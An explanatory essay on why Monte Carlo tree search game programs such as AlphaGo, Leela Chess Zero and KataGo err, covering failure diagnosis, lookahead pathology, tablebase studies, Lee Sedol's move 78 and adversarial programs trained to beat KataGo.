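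A more direct way to rule out a low prior as the cause is to give every reply the same number of visits. The program must then value its own move by the opponent's best reply, because an average over all the replies would hide a single strong one. For a fair comparison, an ordinary search needs the same total number of visits, which is 25,000 in a Go position with 250 replies and 100 visits each.

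Finally, where an exact solver exists, the researcher can keep the search unchanged and replace the network's estimates with true values. The researcher should do this only at the positions where the search stopped, because an exact value for the position right after the program's own move would reveal the answer without any search.

In the two-move example tree, searching all moves equally fixes only the program that never examined the rare reply, and using exact values fixes only the program that rated that reply at 0.65.

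| Test | The program now gets it right | The program still gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Play the missed reply, search again | The search neglected the reply or stopped too early | Wrong estimates, or the search also neglects a later move of the refutation |
| More visits, same network | The old budget was too small, for whatever reason | A very low prior, or the same error in all the positions visited |
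| Equal visits for every reply | Selection failure | Wrong estimates, or a refutation too deep for the visits available |
| Exact values where the search stopped | Evaluation failure, or depth failure if a few more plies also cure it | Selection failure |

### The same mistake at different budgets

As with Berliner's trapped bishop, one could blame any mistake on either search or evaluation, because unlimited search or a perfect evaluation would prevent it. In a program like AlphaZero, the same trained network produces both the prior and the value, so a low prior for a good move is as much a learning error as a wrong value estimate.

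The argument holds for unlimited search and perfect evaluation, but no program has either. A program has to move after some number of visits, B, so the categories make sense relative to B. A mistake is a selection failure if the same network would choose correctly with the B visits spread evenly over the replies. It is an evaluation failure if the search reached the decisive position within B visits and the estimate there stayed wrong. It is a depth failure if the search followed the right line but stopped too early, and the same evaluation would be correct a few plies further on.

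Berliner's trapped bishop is a depth failure for a program that searches three plies. With the same evaluation and two more plies of ordinary search, the program would find that giving up the pawn doesn't save the bishop. If it needed forty more plies to find this, it would be more useful to call the mistake an evaluation failure. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of failure, so a diagnosis has to include how much extra search was allowed.

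The type of failure can change with the search budget. By the earlier estimate, a reply with a prior of 0.001 that looks 0.1 worse than the best one gets its first visit after about 10,000 visits to the position. Missing that reply at 800 visits is a selection failure, but the program may no longer make the mistake at 100,000. The five-heap Nim program, by contrast, still chose the wrong move after four million visits.

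Knowing that the prior is learned helps explain where a mistake came from, but matters less for deciding how to fix it. A programmer can compensate for a bad prior without retraining, by changing the selection rule or adding visits. If the value estimate is wrong, additional visits keep returning wrong estimates unless the search reaches positions that the network evaluates more accurately.

### What search does to errors

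How much extra visits help depends on whether the errors are independent. Write the network's estimate of position i as

estimate = true value + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the positions share and eᵢ is an error of its own. Suppose each eᵢ typically has a size of 0.1. Averaging 100 positions divides this part of the error by √100, which leaves 0.01. It leaves b exactly as it was, and so would averaging a million.

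Errors need not be identical to cause trouble. If σ is the standard deviation of each error and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average over n positions is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ρ is 0.1, averaging 100 positions cuts the error about threefold instead of tenfold, and averaging more positions cannot reduce it below about 0.32σ. Some correlation is likely because the same network evaluates many similar positions.

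Choosing the move with the highest estimate causes a different problem, because that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose a program has ten moves of equal value and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be too high by about 0.077 on average (1.54 × 0.05), because the program picks whichever move it has overrated most. On the opponent's turn, the program picks the lowest estimate, which tends to be too low. MCTS doesn't avoid this completely, because although it averages its estimates, it returns most often to the moves that look best.

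A shared error doesn't add to this overstatement, and if it raises all ten estimates equally, it doesn't affect the choice of move. It does the most harm when only one move leads to the kind of position the network misjudges. That move then looks better than the others, and searching further along it seems to confirm this.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal separately found that a deeper minimax search can choose worse moves when the errors in its position evaluations are independent of one another. Judea Pearl analysed the effect soon afterwards, and it became known as lookahead pathology.

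*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) proves that searching deeper can bring a program's choice of move close to random. The proof covers a family of artificial game trees without draws, in which a player who can still win always has m moves that keep the win and n that throw it away. The evaluation makes independent errors of the same kind in every position. For almost every such evaluation, and for all but finitely many choices of m and n, the chance of picking a correct move approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, which is the success rate of picking moves at random. This holds until the search reaches the end of the game, where the choice of move becomes perfect.

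The simplest of these trees has one winning and one losing move in every won position. Suppose the evaluation only says "won" or "lost" and is wrong 10% of the time. In a lost position both moves lose, but the search will report a win if it misjudges either of them. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, so backing up the estimates by one ply has nearly doubled the error. In a won position, the search reports a loss only if it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing one correctly, which happens 9% of the time. Let w be the error rate for won positions and l the rate for lost ones. Each extra ply changes them to

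new l = 1 − (1 − w)²

new w = l(1 − w).

If the program breaks ties at random, it chooses the winning move with probability 1 − (l + w)/2, where l and w are the error rates for positions after its own move.

| Plies searched | Chance of the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 7 | 64% |

The figure continues to fall towards 50%, because a deeper search is more likely to give both moves the same value, and then the program has to guess.

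Chess programs improve when they search deeper, so something in real games must prevent lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise an explanation that Nau and others gave in 2010. Pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation can take only a few different values. In real games, neighbouring positions mostly have related values, because a player who is a rook ahead is usually still winning after most moves. If both moves in a won position win, the search above misses the win only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time, so extra plies reduce the error.

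Modern evaluations also distinguish many more than two values, which makes ties rare. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that in a model with real-valued positions, modelling the evaluation's errors appropriately was enough to remove the pathology. However, the 2010 work found pathology in some parts of chess and in variants of Kalah, a game in which players sow counters around a row of pits.

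Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether MCTS can also suffer from lookahead pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. They built artificial trees with an adjustable critical rate, which is the chance that a move other than the designated best one throws away a won position. They also estimated this rate for chess, using 20-ply Stockfish searches in place of the true results. In about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the other moves changed the winner. This probably overstates the danger, because Nguyen and Ramanujan counted any advantage as a win, so a move that turned a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counted as a losing blunder.

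Nguyen and Ramanujan's main theorem concerns trees with a critical rate of 1. UCT with N visits will show the pathology there, even with a perfect evaluation, if its exploration constant c is at least √(N³/(2 log N)). For 100 visits, that threshold is about 330, while the values only range from −1 to 1. With c that large, the values have almost no effect on the search, which spreads its visits evenly, so its averages mix good replies with bad ones. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about how programs normally search. The experiments are more relevant, since they report pathology under a wide range of conditions in these trees.

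### An attacker trained against AlphaZero

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) developed a general method of looking for a program's weaknesses, called approximate best response. As in Rubin's tests, they hold the program fixed and train an attacker against it. The attacker runs its own tree search and uses the program's policy network to predict the program's replies. Its win rate again gives only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

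Two versions of AlphaZero for Go differed in how their value networks learned. One network learned from the final results of games, and the other from its own estimates 25 moves later. The version that learned from final results was clearly weaker, winning only 23.25% of its games against the other. But it was harder to exploit, since the attacker beat it in roughly 20% of games and beat the stronger version in 40%. Both programs used 800 visits per move.

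These bounds were low. Timbers and colleagues then trained an attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with a single visit per move and then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800, which raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the published curve as showing that the attacker wins 90% of games against AlphaZero with no search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

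On that reading, search helped AlphaZero but still left it losing most games. The two percentages don't isolate the effect of adding visits, because the attacker kept learning between them. A cleaner test would finish training the attacker, then play it against the program at every visit count. Even much more search can leave a weakness in place. Wang and colleagues' own attack won 72% of games against KataGo at ten million visits.

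The approximate best response exposed an error involving passing, in which a low prior combined with a confidently wrong value. The four tests can be applied to a simplified case of this combination. Suppose a program should pass because every other move loses an important group of its own stones, as can happen in seki. Its policy network gives passing a prior of 0.001 and one of the losing moves a prior of 0.9. Its value network rates the position at 0.95 after either move, but the true value after the losing move is 0.05.

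Both moves have the same estimated value, so PUCT divides the visits between them in proportion to their priors. Even if an untried move starts with the value of the best move, the search first tries passing after about 900 visits to the losing move. The failure is in the evaluation, although it looks like a selection failure at 800 visits because the search has not yet tried passing. Evaluating the position after the pass gives 0.95, which is correct but no higher than the estimate for the losing move. More visits don't help as long as the positions after the losing move share the error, and giving both moves equal visits produces a tie. With exact values, the losing move drops to 0.05 and the search switches to passing.

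By the fourth test, this is an evaluation failure. But if the policy network had given passing a prior of 0.9, the program would have passed despite the same error in the value network. The program makes the mistake only because both outputs are wrong, so correcting either one is enough in this position. Correcting only the prior, however, would leave the wrong value estimate in place, and the program could lose because of it in other positions.

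### Chess endgames with known results

Chess endgame tablebases list the exact, calculated outcome and the best moves for all positions with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, used them to check Leela Chess Zero in all three- and four-piece positions where a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so winning slowly was not a mistake.

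They compared a strong network with one from very early in training. Adding up their counts for the six kinds of four-piece endgame, which contain about 20.6 million positions, gives the following numbers of mistakes:

| Network | Policy alone | With 400 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

A search of 400 visits removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes and 91.7% of the weak one's. But the weak network with search made more than three times as many mistakes as the strong network without search. The strong network with 400 visits made no mistakes in the three-piece endgames.

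Larger budgets usually reduced the mistakes further. The table gives the strong network's mistakes per million positions in two of the harder endgames.

| Endgame and correct result | Policy alone | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and pawn each, win | 4,390 | 102 | 33 | 15 |
| King and pawn each, draw | 4,450 | 62 | 15 | 3 |
| Queen against rook, draw | 20,100 | 293 | 141 | 12 |

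The improvement was less regular in some endgames. With a pawn against a rook, for example, the published error rates rose between 800 and 1,600 visits.

Haque and colleagues also sorted the queen-against-rook positions by the number of plies to checkmate. For drawn positions, they used the longest checkmate that a wrong move would allow. When checkmate was near, a search of 400 visits corrected every mistake the policy network made, however bad its priors were. The remaining mistakes all came in positions where checkmate was far off. As in tic-tac-toe, a small search fully corrected the network's errors only near the end of the game.

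Three of their examples show what happened inside the search. The first value is the network's estimate right after the move, before any further search.

| Correct move / wrong move | Priors | First values | Visits until Leela chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen to g1 / queen to a1 | 0.097 / 0.107 | 0.348 / 0.007 | A few |
| Pawn to d4 / king to b3 | 0.356 / 0.348 | 0.105 / 0.146 | About 2,700 |
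| King to d3 / king to c3 | 0.284 / 0.323 | 0.850 / 0.914 | About 12,000 |

The priors of the two moves are similar in each case, so a low prior can't explain the delays. In the queen example, the policy gave the wrong move a higher prior, but the value network corrected this almost immediately. In the other two positions, the value network rated the wrong move higher, and Leela had to reach later positions that the network evaluated more accurately. In the pawn example, the average for the correct move rose sharply at about 2,200 visits, when the search was deep enough to confirm the win.

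At 1,600 visits, both of these mistakes are therefore evaluation failures, even though more search corrects them. A researcher who had only increased the number of visits could easily have mistaken them for selection failures.

Haque (2021) extended the study to five-piece endgames in a master's thesis of the same title. Some of them were still far too difficult even for the strongest available network with a deep search.

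### Go endgames with known results

Late in a game of Go, the unsettled parts of the board may be small areas that no longer affect each other. An exact solver can then solve each area separately and combine the results, even when the whole solution is more than 60 moves long. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo on 22 endgame problems from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White is to move in each problem and wins by half a point with perfect play, so losing a single point loses the game.

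They also used a modified version of each problem, in which safe stones separate the areas more clearly, and two larger sets of positions. One set came from playing out nine of the modified problems perfectly, and the other from removing some areas from a large problem. They ran every test five times because KataGo's choices vary between runs.

| Positions | Weak network, policy alone | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, policy alone | Strong network, 100 visits |
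|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| 126 from perfect games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from parts of one problem | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The percentages show how often the chosen move was correct. The two larger sets are easier, partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original and modified problems have only one or two. On these harder problems, 100 visits helped the strong network much more than the weak one.

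Husna and Müller then doubled the visits ten times, from 100 to 102,400. The weak network improved steadily on the hard problems but reached only about 60%. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. This resembles lookahead pathology, but each of the 22 problems accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so a few changed moves can produce a visible decline. Husna and Müller suspect that KataGo often finds the correct move in these positions partly by chance.

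In one of the original problems, KataGo never found the only winning move, even in searches of more than 200,000 visits. A losing move that started with a low prior gradually became the top choice, and after 25,600 visits it received almost all new visits. The estimate for the winning move rose and then fell. KataGo gave every move less than a 40% chance of winning, although the position was won. The winning move's low prior can't fully explain the failure, because the losing move also started with a low prior and was still searched heavily.

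KataGo failed in the opposite way on a modified problem. It began to choose a winning move at about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in longer searches. Its estimates for the losing moves stayed high throughout, so they didn't distinguish those moves from the winning ones.

Both cases look like evaluation failures at every budget tried. Husna and Müller say the network has not learned the exact relative values of some endgame moves, especially in long corridors of empty points, and often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less. In perfect-game positions with a single best kind of move by the solver's measure, the strong network with 100 visits found a winning move 97.6% of the time but the best kind only 85% of the time. The difference would rarely matter in an ordinary game, because few games come down to half a point.

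KataGo also played out the perfect-game positions against the solver, using the strong network and 500 visits per move, and kept the win in 90.8% of them. That is lower than its 98.3% for single moves with only 100 visits, presumably because winning a match requires several correct moves in a row. When researchers solved Awari, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, they found that two leading programs thought to play almost perfectly had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

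## Lee Sedol's move 78 against AlphaGo

The best-known case of an unanticipated move beating a Go program is Lee Sedol's move 78 in his fourth game against AlphaGo, played in Seoul on 13 March 2016. DeepMind identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as its mistake. A common explanation is that AlphaGo had given move 78 a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of being played and so had not searched it, but this does not by itself explain a mistake made after move 78 was on the board.

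### From the wedge to resignation

AlphaGo had already won the match by taking the first three games. Lee had been probing it for weaknesses, and in game 3 he set up a double ko. A ko is a place where the players could capture single stones back and forth forever, so the rule against repeating a position makes a player who has just lost a stone play elsewhere before recapturing. That move is usually a threat the opponent has to answer. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls in the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that no earlier Go program had handled double kos correctly, but AlphaGo handled this one perfectly.

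In game 4 AlphaGo played Black. Each side had two hours, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Lee took territory early, let AlphaGo build up a large area in the centre, and invaded it late. The professional commentator Michael Redmond told Garlock of the American Go E-Journal that Lee had been trying this strategy since game 2 and that this was the first time it had worked.

Move 78 was a wedge, a white stone placed between black ones, at L11 near the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied at K10. White's group in the centre eventually broke out, according to apetresc (2016) in the Go forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*.

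Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, tweeted during the game that AlphaGo had made a mistake at move 79 but only realised it around move 87. NPR (2016) quotes his clarification that by this he meant only the output of the value network, which "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87". AlphaGo's estimate therefore still favoured Black for eight plies after the mistake.

AlphaGo then played several moves that lost points. IBTimes UK's *Go world champion Lee Sedol scores first victory against Google's DeepMind AlphaGo* reports that commentators wondered whether these unexpected moves were errors or an unusual strategy that would win again. Lee had used up his two hours and was in overtime, but he answered accurately. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) records that AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

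### Pointless moves in a lost position

AlphaGo chose moves by their estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. A player who expects to lose might try to keep the margin small, but AlphaGo's objective did not reward this, because a loss by three points counted the same as a loss by thirty.

When every line is losing, all the estimates are close to zero and small errors can decide which move ranks highest. Some of these errors favour moves that a human would call pointless. Suppose a quiet move leaves Black with a true winning chance of 0.05, but he can instead make a threat that has one obvious answer. His chance falls to 0.04 if White answers, because he has wasted a useful possibility, and rises to 0.9 if White ignores the threat.

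Under minimax the threat is worth 0.04, so the quiet move is better. But MCTS averages over its visits. If 98 of 100 visits go to the right answer and 2 go to replies that ignore the threat, the average is

(98 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.057,

and the threat looks better. After White answers, the program faces a similar choice on its next turn and may make another threat. AlphaGo also took half of each evaluation from a fast playout, and the weak player that conducted the playouts would have missed the right answer more often than a professional.

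Such threats can also postpone the loss beyond the part of the tree that the program searches well, as the pawn sacrifices did in Berliner's examples. In an even game the averaging error usually matters less, because good and bad moves differ by much more than a hundredth or two.

A human in AlphaGo's position would look for complications that a tired opponent with 60 seconds a move might misjudge. AlphaGo did not distinguish between mistakes that Lee might make and mistakes that no professional would make. According to apetresc, it "threw away all the aji" in the position. Aji is the Go term for possibilities that a player keeps in reserve, such as threats to use later in a ko.

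This is how such a search can go wrong in general, and some of AlphaGo's moves may have had other causes. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) records that Hassabis said his team would find out why there were so many mistakes once they were back in London. AlphaGo was already losing by move 87, so the odd moves after it cannot explain why.

### Whether the wedge was sound

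Move 78, famous as a "divine" move, probably does not work against the best reply, L10, directly below the wedge. L10 puts the white stone in atari, meaning Black threatens to capture it next move. On the day of the game, apetresc asked whether White could then do better than fight a ko for his group's life, which he would be unlikely to win because Black had so many threats nearby.

In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, Solomon also judged L10 stronger than AlphaGo's K10, but he still thought the wedge was Lee's best move because it made the position as complicated as possible. On this view, Lee was already behind and chose the line in which a mistake was most likely.

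Professionals did not find L10 easy to see. According to another contributor to the discussion, the professional An Younggil said he had missed it while watching the game. Solomon pointed to the passages on the wedge in commentaries by Gu Li and Ke Jie, two of the strongest players in the world, and neither discussed L10. But a strong amateur wrote that the two possible ataris were the first moves he had thought of.

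Later programs also evaluate White as behind, though not all of them find the wedge at L10. In 2018 a Go player analysed the game with Leela Zero, using a fairly small network. Before move 78, Leela Zero gave Black more than an 80% chance of winning, and it never searched the wedge in about five million visits. After the player entered the wedge, Leela Zero made the same replies as AlphaGo, including K10, even with a million visits. The two programs first differed at move 83, where AlphaGo had played N8. Leela Zero's top choice was L15 for the first 1.7 million visits, then L14.

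The player had Leela Zero play the game out against itself from there, with two million visits per move, and Black won. So K10 may not have been the losing move, and AlphaGo may still have been able to win at move 83. But this was only one game, and the same network played both sides, so both may have missed White's best continuation.

AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a Go analysis website, reports that KataGo also favours Black and would "keep a comfortable lead in the continuation". A favourable estimate for Black does not show that a program has analysed the wedge correctly, because Leela Zero also evaluated the position as winning for Black and still chose the inferior reply.

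If Black is ahead after L10, AlphaGo's move 77 did not lose the game by allowing the wedge. Move 77 may have been good even if AlphaGo chose it without examining Lee's reply.

### Where the 1 in 10,000 comes from

In a post after the match, Google reported that, according to its data, move 78 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. The post gives the same figure for AlphaGo's move 37 in game 2, but only for that move does it specify the chance "of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's website still gives 1 in 10,000 for both moves. According to the British Go Association, Hassabis said on BBC radio that AlphaGo had given move 78 a vanishingly small probability.

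The figure very probably comes from the policy network that predicted human moves. The search also based its prior for each move on that network's prediction. Both moves have the same round number, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Silver says that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo was therefore able to examine and choose a good move even though its prior was about 1 in 10,000.

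AlphaGo's speed makes this plausible. Hassabis said during the match that it could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, and other DeepMind slides give 60,000. At those speeds, a minute's search would cover 600,000 to 3.6 million positions. By the earlier estimate, that is roughly enough for the search to first try a move with a prior of 0.0001. Once the search had tried move 37 and received a good estimate, it would have returned to that move quickly.

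Move 78 was harder for AlphaGo's search to reach than move 37 because it was Lee's reply rather than AlphaGo's own next move. While AlphaGo was choosing move 77, only visits that passed through that move counted towards the number needed before the search first tried the wedge. AlphaGo quite possibly never examined the wedge before Lee played it, as later happened with Leela Zero. In the terms used for the small tree, that would be a selection failure only if it made AlphaGo choose a worse move 77 than it otherwise would have.

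### What went wrong at move 79

When AlphaGo chose move 79, at K10, the wedge was already on the board and every visit started from that position, so the wedge's low prior could no longer stop the search from exploring it. If K10 was a mistake, the cause must be either how the search treated later moves or how it evaluated the positions that followed.

The low prior of move 78 could still have had an indirect effect. MCTS can keep the part of its tree that follows from the moves played, so a reply it has searched heavily may already have many thousands of visits when the next search begins, while one it has barely searched has few or none. A human usually stops to think after an unexpected move, but AlphaGo took only its usual minute or so over move 79, according to a chart of thinking times that a contributor posted in the same discussion as Solomon. Its total search of the position may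 therefore have been smaller than on a normal turn.

This fits one of the two weaknesses that Lee thought he had found. As DW reports, he said that AlphaGo responded badly to an unexpected move and that it had more difficulty with the black stones. (AlphaGo had beaten him with Black in game 2, so the match offers little evidence for the second point.)

But a shortage of time at move 79 does not explain why AlphaGo's estimate collapsed only at move 87. AlphaGo searched again before moves 81, 83 and 85, each time from a position two plies further along Lee's line. The contributor who posted the chart concluded that thinking longer at move 79 would very probably not have helped. That seems right, unless AlphaGo was still winning at some of those moves, as the Leela Zero game suggests it might have been.

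Low priors on later moves are a better explanation. AlphaGo may have searched L10 too few times to determine how good it was. The priors came from a network that predicted human moves, and at least one professional missed L10. But L10 is an atari, which is among the first replies a Go player learns to consider, so the network is unlikely to have given it a prior as low as the wedge's.

AlphaGo could also have examined L10 properly and still preferred K10 because it neglected White's best answers to K10. Lee's continuation may have contained several moves with low priors. The number of visits needed to find such a line rises steeply with each low-prior move, so the search could have kept missing it until Lee had played most of it.

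The other diagnosis is that the search reached the decisive positions but the value network evaluated them wrongly. Hassabis's clarification supports this, because he referred specifically to the value network. If he meant the network's direct estimate of the position on the board, neglected moves cannot explain the 70%, because the network produces that estimate before any search. In that case, the network was wrong about positions in which White was already winning. If he meant the winning chance that AlphaGo reported after its search, the figure was an average over many positions and could have stayed high because the search kept leaving out White's best moves.

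Even on the literal reading, the search contributed to the failure. Searching further ahead is meant to correct a mistaken first estimate, and here it failed to do so for several turns. The search may have followed the wrong lines, stopped too early on the right one, or produced the same mistaken estimate at every position it reached.

One practical test for telling these failures apart is to play the reply that the program missed and let it search again. This happened in the game itself when Lee played the wedge at move 78, and AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances stayed high afterward. AlphaGo therefore needed more than to see move 78, but either a wrong evaluation or the neglect of a later move could still explain the failure.

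Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many visits L10 and White's answers to K10 received at move 79, and how the value network rated the positions at the ends of those lines. A winning chance for each move is not enough, because the same change in it could come from the value network rating a lost position correctly for the first time or from the search trying the right move for the first time. In September 2016, according to the American Go E-Journal (2016), DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games by Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. They include AlphaGo's assessments during play, which can show when its assessment changed but not which of the two causes was responsible. Outsiders cannot repeat the search either, because DeepMind never released the program that played in Seoul.

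### DeepMind's fix

On 29 June 2016 Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University. A viewer transcribed his slide in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum discussion opened by wineandgolover (2016). On the slide, Huang asked whether the cause was the horizon effect, because the answer lay too deep in the search tree, or a weakness of the value network, because the training set had too few similar positions. He then stated that the latest version no longer had the problem.

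Huang's slide listed a depth failure and an evaluation failure as possible causes, both phrased as questions, and did not mention the 1-in-10,000 figure. Three months after the game, DeepMind either had not settled on a cause or chose not to present one.

AlphaGo now found the correct reply to move 78, and the viewer's impression was that DeepMind had achieved this mostly through more training. If so, the fix doesn't show what caused the original mistake, because more training changes the policy network and the value network together. AlphaGo could have improved because the policy network gave L10 or White's answers a higher prior, because the value network judged the resulting positions better, or both. DeepMind could have separated these effects by running the same search on the position after move 78 twice, once with the new policy network and the old value network, and once with the old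 policy network and the new value network.

Correct play in this position is also weak evidence of correct play in others. Someone in the Leiden audience asked how many more weaknesses like the one in game 4 AlphaGo's network had. DeepMind's programmers would have had difficulty looking for them by hand because, according to NPR, they did not consider themselves good enough at Go to test the program's weaknesses.

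### Silver's account of "delusions"

Silver later described game 4 as an instance of a recurring fault. Before the match, his team had found that in about one game in five AlphaGo developed what they called a delusion, a gap in its knowledge that made it misjudge the position for tens of moves. It seemed to play far above human level except when it had a delusion, when it seemed to play far below. Silver therefore predicted a 4–1 win for AlphaGo.

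At that rate, and if games are independent, the chance of getting through five games without a delusion is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so AlphaGo was more likely than not to have at least one. DeepMind therefore had reason to expect such a fault, though Lee still had to find the sequence that exposed it.

Silver's account combines the two diagnoses without choosing between them. The word "delusion" suggests an evaluation failure, and Silver says that AlphaGo would misunderstand and misevaluate positions. But among the sources of such errors he lists the human training games, the nature of the search and the algorithm itself, and he also says that AlphaGo had not predicted Lee's sequence.

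DeepMind's team also could not always tell during a game whether a confident estimate that looked wrong to them was a delusion or a correct judgement. In game 5 they were convinced that AlphaGo had another delusion, because it kept predicting a win in a position that they thought was going badly wrong. They realised only in the last few moves that AlphaGo had been right.

Silver's remedy was more reinforcement learning. If a program rates a position as winning and then loses, the result shows that its estimate was too high, and training can correct the error. He applied the same idea to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. Another later version won all 60 of its games against strong human players.

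The remedy works only if the training games produce the loss, and a self-play opponent with the same delusion may not find the moves that cause it. When Fridman asked whether correcting one error might introduce others, Silver agreed that it does. He argued that the program still progresses towards perfect play, and is certain to do so if it can store every position separately in a table. No real program can do that for Go, so the guarantee does not cover AlphaGo or its successors.

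Silver also predicted that AlphaZero run with more computing power would beat the old version by 100 games to none, and that the same would happen again a few years later with yet more power. Such results would be good evidence of growing strength, but not of low exploitability.

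## A strategy that loses to amateurs and beats the Go program KataGo

Unlike AlphaGo, KataGo is open source, so anyone can play against it, see its estimate of any position and repeat a search with more visits. Wang and colleagues used this access to train a program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo, the victim. The adversary won almost every game against the victim but lost to a novice.

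They chose the strongest version of KataGo that had a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move.

### Training against a frozen victim

The adversary can only place stones and pass, like any other player. During training, it can run any position through KataGo's network and use the output, but it has no access to the network's internal settings. Its own network starts from random settings and is much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40.

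The adversary trains as AlphaZero does, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself. KataGo's network never changes, so the adversary can exploit the same weakness repeatedly. The adversary learns only from positions where it is to move, because its task is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

An ordinary MCTS program uses its own policy network for both sides when it searches. The adversary uses its own network only for its own moves, and samples KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a trap wins unless KataGo finds one particular reply, to which its policy network gives a probability of 0.02. A minimax search would evaluate the trap as if KataGo always found the reply, and so reject it. The adversary's search tries the reply in only about one visit out of 50, so it rates the trap as an almost certain win.

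These predictions are good when KataGo plays without search, but when it searches, it may find a reply they miss. Wang and colleagues also built a version of the adversary that runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns. This version predicts KataGo's replies better but multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so they used the simpler version for training and for most of their tests.

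A random network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn very slowly, so the adversary trained against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. It began with an early snapshot from KataGo's training and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. For the attack that beat KataGo with search, the curriculum had 28 stages. The first 11 were snapshots playing without search, and the rest were the final network with search, starting at 2 visits and doubling at each stage up to 131,072. In the stages with search, the adversary had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

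### The passing attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search, and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary takes one corner of the board and leaves the rest to KataGo, apart from a few weak stones it scatters there. KataGo could easily capture these stones but passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, the empty area around the uncaptured stones doesn't count for KataGo, so the adversary wins with its corner.

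In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost the 247 in which it passed and won the other three. After its last move, its value network always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. One move later, it had lost by an average of 86 points. The adversary's network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of these games, and it won 98.8%. Even a small network can therefore learn to evaluate such positions if they occur in its training games.

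Under human rules, KataGo would have won, because the players would have removed the weak stones as dead. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo was passing as a human would when the game seemed over. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the optional features that make KataGo do this. KataGo's network also receives the scoring rules as input, and its training had used variants of these rules at least as often as any others. KataGo therefore lost under the rules it was set to play by. The objection is still partly fair, because these losses are little evidence of how well KataGo judges positions that people would score by agreement.

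A small amount of search stops the passing attack. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 87.8% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15.3% when it did not. At 16 visits, even exact simulation won only 8%, and from 32 visits the attack no longer worked. The adversary's pass comes one ply after KataGo's and ends the game, so a search that reaches it can use the true result instead of an estimate. KataGo's mistake without search is therefore a depth failure, even though the value network's estimate was also badly wrong.

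### A defence against passing too early

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory that the opponent could not take even if KataGo passed every turn. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, as the defended version won 46.1% of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits.

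The rule also created a new weakness. In seki, the right move is often to pass, but the rule does not allow the defended program to do so, so it attacks and loses its own stones. One adversary learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to the original KataGo, which could pass.

The main adversary restarted training from random settings, this time against the defended KataGo, and found a different attack. About 40% of the way through training, it was beating KataGo playing without search by getting it to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that KataGo could capture. KataGo could usually have saved the group until the last move. The attack won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, probably because a search one or two plies deep finds the capture.

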